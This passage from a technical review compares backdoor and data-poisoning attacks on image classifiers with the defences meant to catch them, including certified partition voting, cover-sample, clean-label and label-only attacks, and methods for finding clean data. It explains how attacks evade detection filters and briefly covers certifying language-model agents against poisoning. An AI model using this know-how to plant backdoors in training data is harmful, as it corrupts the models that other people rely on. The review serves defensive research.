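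If recognising an object takes 1,000 examples, N/n is 50 for CIFAR-10 and 400,000 for a dataset of 400 million images. More data therefore helps against a fixed number of poisoned examples. This is consistent with Manoj and Blum's result that clean data cannot dilute the poison, because they consider a single classifier trained on all the data, whereas DPA can split a larger dataset into more parts. More data does not help against an attacker who controls a fixed share of it, because the tolerable share is 0.1% for both datasets.

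The conjecture also implies that DPA is within a constant factor of the best possible method if its networks learn as efficiently as possible. A trainer can then get larger certificates by finding networks that need less data. Wang and colleagues tested this by using stronger random alterations of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the networks reached the same accuracy with half as much data, so the trainer could use twice as many parts, and DPA tolerated about twice as many changes. On traffic signs, it tolerated more than three times as many.

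*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates the power of attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, because the poison that changes one prediction may not change another. This objection is weaker for backdoor attacks, because the same poisoned images can affect every input with the trigger.

### Beyond small images

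ImageNet has 1.28 million training images but 1,000 classes, so it has fewer images per class than CIFAR-10. Wang and Feizi tested DPA on a version reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A single network was 52.5% accurate. Accuracy fell to 35.9% with the training data split into three parts, which can certify at most one change, and to 18.3% with 16 parts, which can certify at most eight.

Computing time was less of a problem. Wang and Feizi made the networks narrower as the number of parts increased, so training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single network, but classifying the 50,000 test images took 78 seconds instead of 14.

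In practice, voting can stop attacks much larger than the certificate covers. The proof assumes that one poisoned image is enough to teach a network the trigger, but a network usually needs several. Wang and Feizi poisoned 32 images with a 16-by-16-pixel black square, which gave each of the 16 parts two poisoned images on average. The attack succeeded 70% of the time against the single network and 23% against the ensemble. With 384 poisoned images, it succeeded 97% of the time against the ensemble. A one-pixel trigger was harder to learn. With 1,281 poisoned images, that attack succeeded 67% of the time against the single network and 0.35% against the ensemble.

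*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies partition voting to another kind of data, a network of linked documents. Dividing the network into 100 parts reduced accuracy on clean data to just over 20%. Accuracy rose back to between 70% and 80% in most cases after extra training in which the models labeled further examples for themselves and one another.

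In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) certify that an attacker cannot make an ensemble of language models produce a particular harmful output. This is easier than certifying that the output cannot change at all. If the votes in the horse example were for the next word of a text, 45 changes to the training data could produce a tie for first place, but an attacker would need at least 75 to bring a harmful word with no votes level with the winner. They certified the tool calls of an AI agent against changes to up to 0.5% of the training data. Partition voting also reduced the measured success of backdoor attacks from between 40% and 48% to below 6%. The main obstacle is speed, because many models have to vote on the text as the ensemble generates it.

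## Which attacks break the assumptions?

Attackers have found a way round every kind of defence that relies on assumptions about how poisoned images behave. They can poison very few images, put the trigger on correctly labelled images as well as mislabelled ones, leave every label correct, or change only the labels. *Prototype-Guided Robust Learning against Backdoor Attacks* (Guo, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that each of eight existing defences, given at most 100 clean images, failed against at least one of three attacks.

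### Cover samples blur the groups

Suppose an attacker stamps a trigger on 300 CIFAR-10 images from all ten classes, relabels a random 150 of them "airplane" and leaves the other 150 with their correct labels. These other images are cover samples. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, built two attacks this way to defeat filters that look for a separate group in the network's features. In both, a triggered image gets

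- the target label with probability 1 − η
- its own correct label with probability η

In an ordinary dirty-label attack, η is 0, and a network can fit all the poisoned images with one strong response to the trigger, which separates their features from those of clean images. With cover samples, the same response would misclassify a triggered horse that is still labeled "horse". The network has to combine the trigger with other details of each image to predict the label, so the features of a poisoned horse retain more information about the horse.

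Cover samples also weaken the backdoor. Qi and colleagues make up for this by using a weaker trigger in training than at test time. Adaptive-Blend cuts the Hello Kitty overlay of the Blend attack into 16 pieces and puts a random half of them on each training image, with a mask value of 0.15. At test time the attacker uses the whole overlay at 0.2. Adaptive-Patch puts one of four partly transparent patches on each training image and two solid ones on each test image. It also uses more cover samples, with η at two thirds instead of a half. Varying the trigger also helps the attacker by scattering the poisoned images in the feature space.

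The table shows how four filters did on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images, a rate of 0.3%. SCAn is another method that looks for two groups within a class. All figures are percentages.

| Attack | ASR, no defence | Recall, spectral signatures | Recall, activation clustering | Recall, SCAn | Recall, SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
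| Blend | 89.0 | 53.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 5.7 |
| CLB | 93.6 | 94.4 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 1.6 |
| TaCT | 96.5 | 62.9 | 33.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.7 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 76.5 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.9 | 69.0 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 97.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.8 |

The test conditions favoured the defences. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE received the true number of poisoned images, and each filter could use the better of two networks, one trained with random image alterations and one without.

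A low poisoning rate or a varied trigger is not enough on its own to beat SPECTRE. When an ordinary Blend attack used only 50 poisoned images, SPECTRE caught 84% of them. When Adaptive-Blend was run without cover samples, SPECTRE caught 67% of its poisoned images, and the attack success rate fell to 9%. The attacker also has to keep the number of poisoned images small. With 1,000 of them, both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect, even though the number of cover samples rose in proportion.

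The attacks were less effective in some other settings. Spectral signatures caught 74% of Adaptive-Patch's images on the German traffic signs, and 59% of Adaptive-Blend's on CIFAR-10 with a different network, VGG-16. On the traffic signs, SPECTRE caught no images from either attack, but it also missed every image from an ordinary Blend attack, so the cover samples did not cause the failure.

### Triggers that need the right class

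Di Tang and colleagues had already used cover samples in TaCT, whose trigger works only on images from one source class. If that class is horse, the attacker labels triggered horse images as airplanes and adds triggered images of other classes, such as cats and ships, with their correct labels. The network must therefore detect both a horse and the trigger to predict "airplane".

TaCT is easier to detect than Adaptive-Blend, probably because its labels follow a rule. A network can learn "horse plus trigger" as one more category with its own place in the feature space. Adaptive-Blend relabels images at random, so there is no such category. SCAn and SPECTRE caught all of TaCT's poisoned images on CIFAR-10 but none on the traffic signs, where spectral signatures caught 97.5%.

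Other kinds of defence also had trouble with TaCT. In Pu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 63% of the time against D-BR, the same rate as with no defence, and 48% of the time against ABL.

### Why the network learns the poison later

Cover samples also break the early-learning assumption. A poisoned horse image pushes the network to connect the trigger with "airplane", while a triggered ship labelled "ship" pushes it to ignore the trigger. If half of the triggered images have the target label, the best prediction from the trigger alone gives "airplane" a probability of about a half, so the loss on a poisoned image cannot fall much below 0.69. With η at two thirds, this limit rises to about 1.10. To reduce the loss further, the network has to learn the poisoned images more or less one by one, and by then it will have learned many clean images.

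Guo and colleagues trained a network for ten epochs and measured how well a low loss identified poisoned images. A score of 1 means that every poisoned image had a lower loss than every clean one, and 0.5 is chance. For the Adaptive-Blend attack, the score was below 0.5 at poisoning rates of both 5% and 0.3%, so the network tended to learn the clean images first.

A low poisoning rate has a milder effect. For attacks without cover samples, the score fell as the rate dropped from 5% to 0.3% but stayed above 0.5. This does not help a defence that isolates only the images with the lowest loss, because a few hundred easy clean images can fill the lowest 1% and leave no room for poisoned ones. When Qi and colleagues ran ABL on a BadNets attack with 150 poisoned images, only 4.2% of the images it isolated were poisoned, or about 21 out of 500. The share was 0.4% for Blend and zero for both adaptive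 attacks.

One part of Guo and colleagues' defence filters samples by their features, using a few clean images. It caught 99% of Adaptive-Blend's poison at a poisoning rate of 5% but only 7% at 0.3%. An attacker therefore needs both cover samples and a low poisoning rate to get past a feature-based filter, while either one can be enough against a loss-based filter.

### Eight defences, three attacks

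Guo and colleagues compared the defences on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They chose attacks with different properties:

- Pattern is a BadNets-style attack with a 6-by-6-pixel patch. It succeeded at least 99% of the time without a defence at either rate.
- Adaptive-Blend uses false labels and cover samples. It succeeded 82% of the time at a rate of 5% and 51% at 0.3%.
- Freq is the faint repeating pattern that Li, Pang and colleagues designed to poison contrastive learning. All its labels are correct. It succeeded 99% of the time at 5% and 70% at 0.3%.

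Each cell in the table gives recall and then the false positive rate, in per cent. A filter that picked images at random would have the same value for both.

| Defence | Clean images used | Pattern, 5% | Pattern, 0.3% | Adaptive-Blend, 5% | Adaptive-Blend, 0.3% | Freq, 5% | Freq, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABL | None | 95 / 1 | 2 / 5 | 0 / 5 | 0 / 5 | 93 / 1 | 1 / 5 |
| PIPD | None | 95 / 0 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 91 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
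| DBD | None | 99 / 47 | 100 / 49 | 97 / 47 | 100 / 50 | 30 / 51 | 64 / 49 |
| D-ST | None | 100 / 8 | 100 / 7 | 29 / 27 | 21 / 19 | 30 / 18 | 91 / 80 |
| Victim and Beneficiary | None | 100 / 19 | 65 / 36 | 5 / 25 | 8 / 45 | 100 / 41 | 100 / 48 |
| Adaptive splitting (ASD) | 100 | 100 / 47 | 12 / 50 | 39 / 51 | 33 / 50 | 91 / 49 | 62 / 49 |
| Confusion training | 100 | 100 / 23 | 100 / 41 | 91 / 62 | 64 / 69 | 100 / 56 | 73 / 67 |

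CBD, the eighth defence, has no row because it does not filter the data. It needs no clean images either. Like ABL, PIPD and ASD, it stopped Pattern and Freq at 5% and failed in the other four cases.

ABL's recall on the patch fell from 95% to 2% when the poisoning rate dropped. It caught three of the 150 poisoned images, fewer than a random selection of the same size would have. ASD, the method of *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, had the same problem despite using clean images, because it also relies on early learning.

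DBD worked against attacks with cover samples or low poisoning rates as long as the poisoned images had false labels. But it made Freq more effective. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, Freq succeeded more than 89% of the time with DBD and 70% without it, because the contrastive stage had encoded the pattern in the features.

D-ST works when the trigger is a patch that rotation disturbs, but the other two triggers survive that kind of change. Its 91% recall on Freq at the lower rate means little because it also flagged 80% of the clean images. Victim and Beneficiary caught nearly every Freq image but still produced a backdoored model, probably because it keeps training on suspect images without their labels.

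Confusion training worked much better with more clean data. With 100 clean images, its final models had accuracy below 88%, and below 80% against Adaptive-Blend. With 2,000, it detected nearly all the poisoned samples in all three attacks and flagged almost no clean ones.

Some settings may have put the older methods at a disadvantage. Guo and colleagues trained DBD's features for 1,000 epochs, while its designers stopped at 100 to keep triggers out of the features. Guo and colleagues also ran ABL's first stage for ten epochs instead of 20 and isolated 5% of the data instead of 1%. Qi and colleagues isolated 1%, and their results suggest that ABL's failure at 0.3% does not depend on these choices.

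### Do PIPD, MeCa and HARVEY withstand cover samples?

Chen, Wu and Zhou reported that PIPD defends against Adaptive-Blend. Guo and colleagues could confirm this only when they left out the cover samples. PIPD uses ABL to pick the first samples it suspects are poisoned, so if none of them are, its later rounds have no trigger to detect.

MeCa stopped TaCT, Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch on four datasets, but Pu and colleagues tested weaker forms of the last two. They poisoned 5% of the data and used another 1% as cover samples, or one cover sample for every five poisoned images. Qi and colleagues used one cover sample per poisoned image in Adaptive-Blend and two in Adaptive-Patch. They had also found that poisoning a large number of images makes both attacks detectable.

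The shortage of cover samples may also explain why ABL cut Adaptive-Blend's ASR to 3.4% on CIFAR-10 in the MeCa tests. On the other three datasets, Adaptive-Blend's ASR against ABL was still between 37% and 55%. MeCa might well withstand the original attacks too, since it relies on stable predictions rather than low loss, but these results don't show whether it does.

Guo and colleagues did not test HARVEY. If networks learn Adaptive-Blend's images later than most clean ones, HARVEY's first split will probably leave more than half of the poison out of the suspect set, and HARVEY will start by unlearning part of the backdoor it is meant to strengthen. Zhao and Wressnegger's coreset method also relies on early learning and still held Adaptive-Blend to 5.7%, so such defences can work against some versions of this attack.

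### Optimised triggers with correct labels

Narcissus, which Yi Zeng and colleagues published in 2023, is a clean-label attack that optimises the trigger. The attacker trains a substitute network and uses it to find a faint pattern that this network already associates with the target class, such as airplanes. The attacker adds the pattern to some airplane images, and the victim's network learns it as another sign of an airplane. COMBAT, a later attack, trains a second network to generate such triggers.

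The pattern resembles a real feature of the class, which should make the poisoned images harder to tell from clean ones.

Part of such a trigger's success may have nothing to do with poisoning. Guo and colleagues optimised a clean-label trigger to get past their own defence, and it succeeded 66% of the time at a poisoning rate of 5%. But it also succeeded 63% of the time on an undefended network trained on clean data. Filtering could not have prevented that, because the trigger exploits a weakness that ordinary networks already have. Guo and colleagues note that Narcissus also relies on triggers that carry over from one network to another. A fair test of a defence against these attacks should therefore also report the ASR on a clean model.

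An attacker can't simply combine correct labels with cover samples. When Guo and colleagues added cover samples to Freq, its ASR on an undefended network fell to 2% at both poisoning rates. Learning the trigger does little to reduce training loss when the poisoned images are correctly labelled, and cover samples remove that small benefit.

### Poisoned images from a generator

Trainers with little data sometimes use an image generator to make variations of their pictures. Existing clean-label triggers work badly on these generated images. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, averaged over six small datasets, COMBAT's attack success rate fell from 23% on original photographs to 8% on generated ones, and Narcissus's fell from 25% to 18%.

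Their own attack, InvLBA, puts the trigger inside the generator. Stable Diffusion, the generator they used, makes an image by gradually removing noise from a compressed version z and then turning the result into pixels. Partway through, at step 15 of 50, the attack changes z to

z' = (1 + w)·z + b

The attacker uses the same values of w and b for every poisoned image. They are chosen so that a substitute classifier assigns the resulting images to the target class, and the attacker limits how far z' can move from z. The remaining steps make the change harder to see. When 20 volunteers tried to pick the poisoned image out of sets of five, they were wrong 80% of the time, the error rate expected from random guessing.

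With 20% of the target class's images poisoned, InvLBA's attack success rate averaged 72%, ranging from 40% on a dataset with 196 types of car to 98% on a small version of CIFAR-10. This success may partly be the kind of effect Guo and colleagues found, because the attacker fits the trigger to an existing classifier.

Xiang and colleagues tried two defences. DataElixir, which uses a diffusion model to clean the training images, lowered the ASR on the small CIFAR-10 dataset from 98% to 78%. Neural Cleanse, which checks a trained model for signs of a trigger, did not flag the model. Xiang and colleagues did not test any of the training-time defences in the table above.

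### Backdoors made of labels alone

An attacker who controls only the labels can still plant a backdoor. In the FLIP attack, none of the victim's training images contains the trigger. The attacker first trains networks on an ordinary poisoned dataset and records how their weights change, then searches for labels that would make the weights of a network trained on the clean images change in the same way. Finally, the attacker changes the labels that matter most in this search.

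Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 with 1,500 false labels, or 3% of the total. Most of the false labels were on trucks, and most were "deer". The network classified 99.7% of trucks with a faint wave pattern as deer, although no training image contained the pattern.

This defeats any search for a trigger in the training images, but the false labels remain in the data. They are hard to detect with a network trained on them, because it learns to predict them. Dey and Islam checked whether each image's label matched those of its nearest neighbours in a network's feature space. For an attack that makes the network classify dogs as cats, this check separated false labels from true ones with a score of 0.55 on the poisoned network's features, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.995 on features from the same kind of network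 trained with correct labels, and 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels.

Loss was also a poor guide to which labels were false. Contrary to the usual pattern, images with false labels tended to have a higher loss than the others in the trained network, so a filter that removes the lowest-loss images would tend to miss them. Removing the highest-loss images instead would mean deleting 14,382 correctly labelled images to catch 90% of the false labels in the truck attack, and 29,393 in the dog attack.

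SPECTRE stopped the truck attack, with an ASR of 1%, but had to delete 20% of every class. A check based on DINOv2 features did better by deleting 6% of the dataset. It measures whether an image is closer to the average of some other class than to that of its own. Clean accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 90.9% for SPECTRE. The dog attack was harder to stop. It succeeded 95% of the time without a defence, 51% after SPECTRE and 24% after the DINOv2 check. (A network trained on correct labels mistakes 6% of these dogs for cats anyway.)

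An attacker who knows about the DINOv2 check can choose labels that pass it. When the dog attack did this, the check caught only 1.4% of the false labels. Having to pass the check limits the attacker's choice, though, and the resulting backdoor worked only about 24% of the time after the defender deleted the most suspicious 5% of the data. DINOv2 recognises CIFAR-10's classes very well without further training, so the check may do worse on medical scans or satellite pictures.

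### Which defences withstand which attacks

The table covers defences that need no clean reference set. "Holds" means the attack mostly failed, and "mixed" means the outcome varied between attacks, datasets or papers. A blank cell means no test described so far covered that combination. The table has no column for Narcissus or InvLBA because every cell would be blank. It also leaves out certificates, which cover all these attacks but only up to a small number of changes.

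| Defence family | 0.3% poisoned | Cover samples | TaCT | Correct labels | Only labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss during training (ABL, PIPD, CBD) | Fails | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Mixed | Fails |
| Strengthened backdoor (HARVEY, MeCa) | | Holds when there are few | Holds at 5% | Holds | |
| Features learned without labels (DBD) | Holds if labels are false | Holds | | Mixed | Reduces the ASR |
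| Victim and Beneficiary | Fails | Fails | | Mixed | |
| Groups in the features (spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE) | Mixed | Mostly fails at low rates | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Sensitivity to rotation (D-ST, D-BR) | Holds for a patch | Mostly fails | Mostly fails | Mixed | |
| Adversarial perturbation and training (A-ABL) | | | | Holds for CLB | |

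## What do defences use in place of a clean reference set?

Defences without a clean reference set instead use a subset extracted from the poisoned data, a model that someone else trained, or settings that researchers tuned on attacks they had planted themselves. Some recent methods still need a few verified examples. A trainer who has only the suspect dataset therefore cannot use every defence described as needing no clean data.

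### How clean is clean enough?

Even a small amount of poison can make a clean set useless. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a few poisoned or mislabelled examples to the clean set that five methods normally use.

| Method and purpose | Measure | Result with a clean set | Bad examples added | Result with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector, finds poisoned images | Recall, % | 99.95 | 1 in 100 | 3.11 |
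| MNTD, finds backdoored models | Detection score (chance is 50) | 99.92 | 10 in 1,000 | 62.78 |
| Neural Cleanse, removes backdoors | ASR, % | 18.83 | 30 in 1,000 | 62.67 |
| I-BAU, removes backdoors | ASR, % | 12.58 | 8 in 1,000 | 81.82 |
| MW-Net, trains on mislabelled data | Accuracy, % | 91.18 | 20 in 100 | 81.84 |

Checking images by eye does not reliably produce a clean reference set. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 professional annotators to inspect 16 sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, each containing 100 poisoned examples. The annotators missed 8% of the examples where only the label was false and 11% of those where the image was also altered. They missed over 86% of the examples with an altered image and a correct label, compared with about 90% if they had flagged 100 images at random.

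### Sifting clean images out of the poisoned data

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, extracts a clean subset automatically. It doesn't have to find every clean image, because many defences need less than 1% of the dataset. A network trained only on clean images should do badly on a patched horse labelled "airplane". Meta-Sift therefore looks for a part B of the dataset that makes the following sum as large as possible:

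sum of L(θ(B), z) over all images z outside B

θ(B) is the weights of a network trained on B, and L is the loss. The sum could also be large if B contained the poisoned images and the clean ones were outside it. Requiring B to hold at least half of the data rules this out, but only if the poisoned images are a minority.

Nobody could train a network on every possible B, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 for how strongly it belongs in B:

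1. Train a network on the whole dataset for one epoch.
2. Add a tiny second network, with about 100 nodes, that turns an image's loss into a weight. The weights start close to 1.
3. Take a trial training step on a batch, counting each image according to its weight.
4. Adjust the tiny network so that the images with low weights have as high a loss as possible after the trial step. To save time, this calculation uses only some of the last layers.
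5. Take the real training step with the new weights.
6. Repeat the procedure from several random starts, weigh slightly altered copies of every image, and combine the results. Select the images with the highest weights in each class.

Training stops early, so most images keep a high weight, which matches the assumption that most are clean. Zeng and colleagues report that the selected images were 100% clean under a wide range of attacks. Existing defences worked about as well with these images as with randomly chosen clean ones, and sometimes better.

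The reasoning is weaker for clean-label attacks, because a network trained on ordinary airplanes may well recognise an airplane with faint stripes and give it a low loss. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, used Meta-Sift's ranking in reverse and discarded the 1,000 lowest-ranked CIFAR-10 images. At best, these included about 105 of 500 clean-label poisons, well above the ten expected by chance, but hundreds remained further up the ranking. The test did not measure whether the top of the ranking was clean, which is what Meta-Sift is designed to achieve.

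*PAD-FT* (Xu, Gu and Sakurai, 2024) uses a much simpler rule. It starts from a network already trained on the poisoned dataset and takes the 250 images with the lowest loss in each CIFAR-10 class as clean, whereas ABL treats low-loss images as poison. In a dirty-label attack with one target class, the other nine classes contain no poison, so at least 2,250 of the 2,500 selected images are clean. Many of the 250 from the target class could be poisoned, such as horses with a trigger patch labelled "airplane", because a fully trained backdoored network fits poisoned images as well as clean ones.

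PAD-FT then repairs the network. It first caps the activations in each layer, because triggers often cause unusually strong ones. It sets the caps as low as it can without changing the outputs on the selected images much, then retrains only the final layer. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack success rates of BadNets, Blend and WaNet on CIFAR-10 fell to between 6.6% and 8.9%, and average accuracy fell from 92% to 85%. On CIFAR-100 the attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but accuracy dropped by 10 to 19 percentage points.

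When the researchers enlarged the selected set from 1,000 to 6,000 images, both accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) improved at first and then got worse, probably because the larger sets contained more poisoned images. They found the best size by measuring both, but a trainer who does not know the trigger cannot measure ASR.

### Borrowing a model

CLIP is a public model trained on images and their captions. It can classify a photograph without further training by comparing it with the names of the classes. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation*, use it to check the labels. Their method, CGD, gives each image two scores:

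- the cross-entropy of its label under CLIP, which is high if the label doesn't fit the picture
- the cross-entropy of its label under a network trained on the poisoned dataset for five epochs, which is low if the network learned the image early

The first score should catch false labels, including those in attacks that change nothing else. The second should catch clean-label poisons. CGD presumes that an image is clean unless it is in the highest fifth on the first score or the lowest fifth on the second. It treats the highest tenth on the first and the lowest tenth on the second as poisoned. (Xu and colleagues also state these fractions the other way round, but this version fits their remark that about 70% of the data counts as clean.)

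The trainer then fine-tunes the backdoored network to learn from the presumed clean images and unlearn the presumed poison. Another loss term pulls the network's predictions for the presumed poison towards CLIP's. Over 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 91.7% to 93.2%. FLIP, an attack that changes only labels, still succeeded 0.5% of the time. Splitting the data and repairing the network added less than three minutes to ordinary training.

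However, CGD's fractions are fixed, and the dirty-label tests used a poisoning rate of 5%. At a rate of 0.3%, CGD would still unlearn at least 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, even though at most 150 of them could be poisoned.

CGD also needs CLIP to be clearly more accurate than guessing. Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's outputs until its accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell to 7.5%, and CGD still held every attack's success rate to 5% or less. But 7.5% is 15 times the accuracy expected from guessing among 200 classes. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. There, an attack called BPP, which slightly coarsens an image's colours, succeeded 100% of the time despite CGD. Two other attacks on SVHN mostly failed because the second score detected them.

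The trainer must also trust CLIP's training data. The version in these tests was trained on LAION-2B, a web collection several times the size of the one in which Carlini and colleagues found domains for sale. Xu and colleagues tested CGD with backdoored copies of CLIP, including one with the same trigger and target class as the poisoned dataset. Neither backdoor worked more than 0.6% of the time in the repaired network. The trigger was a BadNets patch, which networks learn early, so the second score could detect the poisoned examples without CLIP's help. If CLIP had the same backdoor as the dataset, a trigger that networks learn slowly might evade both scores, but the tests did not include such a trigger.

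CGD can also supply a clean set for other methods. Mode connectivity repair had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 8.1% with CGD's presumed clean images, compared with 55.0% with genuinely clean images equal to 5% of the dataset. Two other methods also improved, probably because CGD's set was about 14 times as large. I-BAU got worse, with its ASR rising from 17.3% to 23.3%. This fits the results of Zeng and colleagues, in which eight poisoned images among 1,000 were enough to make I-BAU fail.

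### Ten clean images per class

Adaptive splitting (ASD), from *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, starts with a pool of ten clean images per class. The network trains on the pool with labels and on all other images without labels. For the first 60 epochs, ASD adds the ten lowest-loss images per class to the pool every five epochs. For the next 30 epochs, the pool contains the half of the dataset with the lowest loss.

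By then the images left out are a mixture of poisoned and difficult clean images, both with a high loss. To separate them, ASD copies the network and trains the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset with labels. The loss drops quickly on poisoned images but hardly moves on difficult clean ones, so ASD adds the images whose loss fell least. Accuracy reached only about 80% without this step. When it was included, accuracy averaged 93.3% and the ASR averaged 1.1% over six attacks on CIFAR-10.

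ASD tolerates some poison in its starting set of 100 images. With three poisoned images, the highest attack success rate was 4.1%. With four, the Blend attack succeeded 99.9% of the time and the CLB attack 98.9%. All four would have the target label, so they would make up four of that class's ten images.

A trainer who picked the ten "airplanes" at random would risk this. In a dirty-label attack at a 5% rate, a third of the images labelled "airplane" are poisoned, and a random ten include at least four poisoned images about 44% of the time. If annotators checked the images first and made errors at the rates above, the chance would fall to about 0.2%. For a clean-label attack that poisons a quarter of the class, the chance would be about 22% without a check and 20% with one.

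Prototype-guided learning (PGRL), which Guo and colleagues propose, also uses ten clean images per class. It first trains a network on these 100 images for five epochs and averages their features to get a prototype for each class. It then combines two rules:

- The network trains on an image only if the nearest prototype belongs to the class on its label. An extra constraint spreads the images over the classes, so that they do not all match one prototype early in training.
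- Each image has a weight between −1 and 1, depending on how close its features are to those of the clean images in its class. The closest 90% have a weight of 1. The network unlearns images with a negative weight until it no longer gives them their label.

The first rule alone caught 95% of the poison from Adaptive-Blend at a poisoning rate of 0.3%, but almost none from Pattern or Freq. The delay that cover samples cause gives the prototypes time to expose the false labels. The second rule alone caught at least 97% of the poison from Pattern and Freq at the same rate, but only 7% from Adaptive-Blend. Together, the rules caught 86% to 100% of the poison in all six tests of these attacks, with a false positive rate of 2% or 3%. The final models had accuracy above 91% and an ASR below 2%.

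Confusion training needs more clean data because it uses mislabelled clean images to disrupt learning. In Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, 2,000 clean images were enough but 100 were not. Qi and colleagues suggest that trainers take and label photographs themselves, or extract a clean set with Meta-Sift.

### Why the newest methods still ask for verified examples

SAGE, published in October 2026, uses 22 verified images on CIFAR-10: two clean images from each class and two confirmed poisons. Han and colleagues argue that certifying hundreds of images takes too much work when the alterations are invisible, and that an inspection careful enough to certify clean images will probably find some poisoned ones too. A confirmed poison shows what to look for, which can't be learned from clean examples because they show only what is normal.

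SAGE compares images using a network trained on CIFAR-100, which the attacker has not touched. For each image x it calculates

g(x) = (sum of exp(τ · s) over the verified poisons) / (sum of exp(τ · s) over all verified images)

where s is the cosine similarity between the features of x and those of the verified image, and τ sets how much similarity counts. SAGE removes x if g(x) is at least 0.5. Two poisons therefore have to outweigh 20 clean images. At τ = 13, they can do so if x is about 0.18 more similar to each poison than to each clean image.

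Han and colleagues first tested triggerless attacks, which alter correctly labelled images to make a model misclassify one particular test image. SAGE caught at least 480 of 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, and the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. SAGE was less effective against clean-label backdoors at a poisoning rate of 1%. It reduced the attack success rate of Narcissus from 91% to 13%, and the rates of three attacks that choose which airplane images to poison from about 90% or more to between 27% and 46%. Confusion training left the success rates of those three attacks between 57% and 81%. Han and colleagues did not test an attacker who makes the poisons unlike one another, or a verified set that contains a mistake.

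*SCR*, from November 2026, assumes 30 clean images per class, following common practice. Its reason for using them is that normal variety within a class can hide the poison. SCR trains a network on the suspect dataset and approximates each image's features h with a weighted average of the features of clean images in the same class. It then keeps the remainder:

r = h − (a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + a₃₀h₃₀)

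The weights a are non-negative, sum to 1 and are chosen separately for each image. An unusual airplane may also leave a large remainder, so SCR looks for many remainders that point the same way. It searches for poison only in classes where this common shift is far larger than in the typical class, and sets the cut-off using the clean images.

Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, at poisoning rates of 1% to 5%, SCR had an average recall of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 2.0%. Confusion training, given the same clean images, had a recall of 80%. SCR flagged nothing in three unpoisoned datasets. Without the step that compares classes, SCR wrongly flagged about half of the clean images. That step assumes a single target class, so an attack on every class at once might leave no class that stands out.

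Thirty images per class is 0.6% of CIFAR-10 but 6% of CIFAR-100, which means verifying 3,000 images. SCR's recall fell when it had only a few images per class.

### Clean data from another source

A trainer who can't verify images in the dataset might collect clean ones elsewhere. *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources for repairing a backdoored CIFAR-10 model, using 2,500 images from each. The table gives the results, in per cent, of plain fine-tuning after a BadNets attack. The last two columns show the effect of a correction that slightly changes each image so that the backdoored model classifies it correctly.

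| Source of the clean images | Accuracy | ASR | Accuracy, corrected | ASR, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images held back from training | 88.72 | 1.90 | 89.05 | 1.50 |
| CIFAR-10 images with changed brightness | 88.23 | 1.57 | 88.56 | 1.47 |
| Computer-generated images | 86.19 | 3.23 | 87.60 | 1.72 |
| ImageNet photographs, reduced in size | 76.42 | 1.67 | 85.06 | 1.14 |

The source of the clean images affected accuracy much more than attack success rate (ASR). Wei and colleagues also tried clean images that the model had already seen in training, which is what Meta-Sift or PAD-FT would supply. These preserved accuracy best but sometimes removed less of the backdoor, for example when used to fine-tune a model after a Blend attack. Wei and colleagues knew exactly which training images were poisoned when they picked the clean ones, so a set extracted without that knowledge would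 probably do worse.

Outside images do less harm when a defence uses them only to get started. ASD also worked when 100 ImageNet photographs replaced its clean CIFAR-10 images. Across all four attacks tested, accuracy was above 92% and the attack success rate was at most 3.5%.

### Settings that depend on knowing the answer

A defence that runs without clean data still depends on it if researchers chose its settings using clean test images or a known trigger. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* reports the best results for Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) from a search over many settings, with an average attack success rate of 2.1% on CIFAR-10. A trainer could not repeat this search without the trigger.

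Xu and colleagues ran ABL on the same dataset at the same poisoning rate, apparently without such a search. The WaNet attack succeeded 81% of the time rather than 2%, and the input-aware attack 83% rather than 5%. The networks also differed, so tuning may not explain the whole difference. In Zhao and Wressnegger's tests, WaNet succeeded 56% of the time even with the best of several thresholds.

Most of the other defences that need no verified examples also have settings that a trainer cannot check.

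| Defence | Setting | How researchers chose it, or what happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
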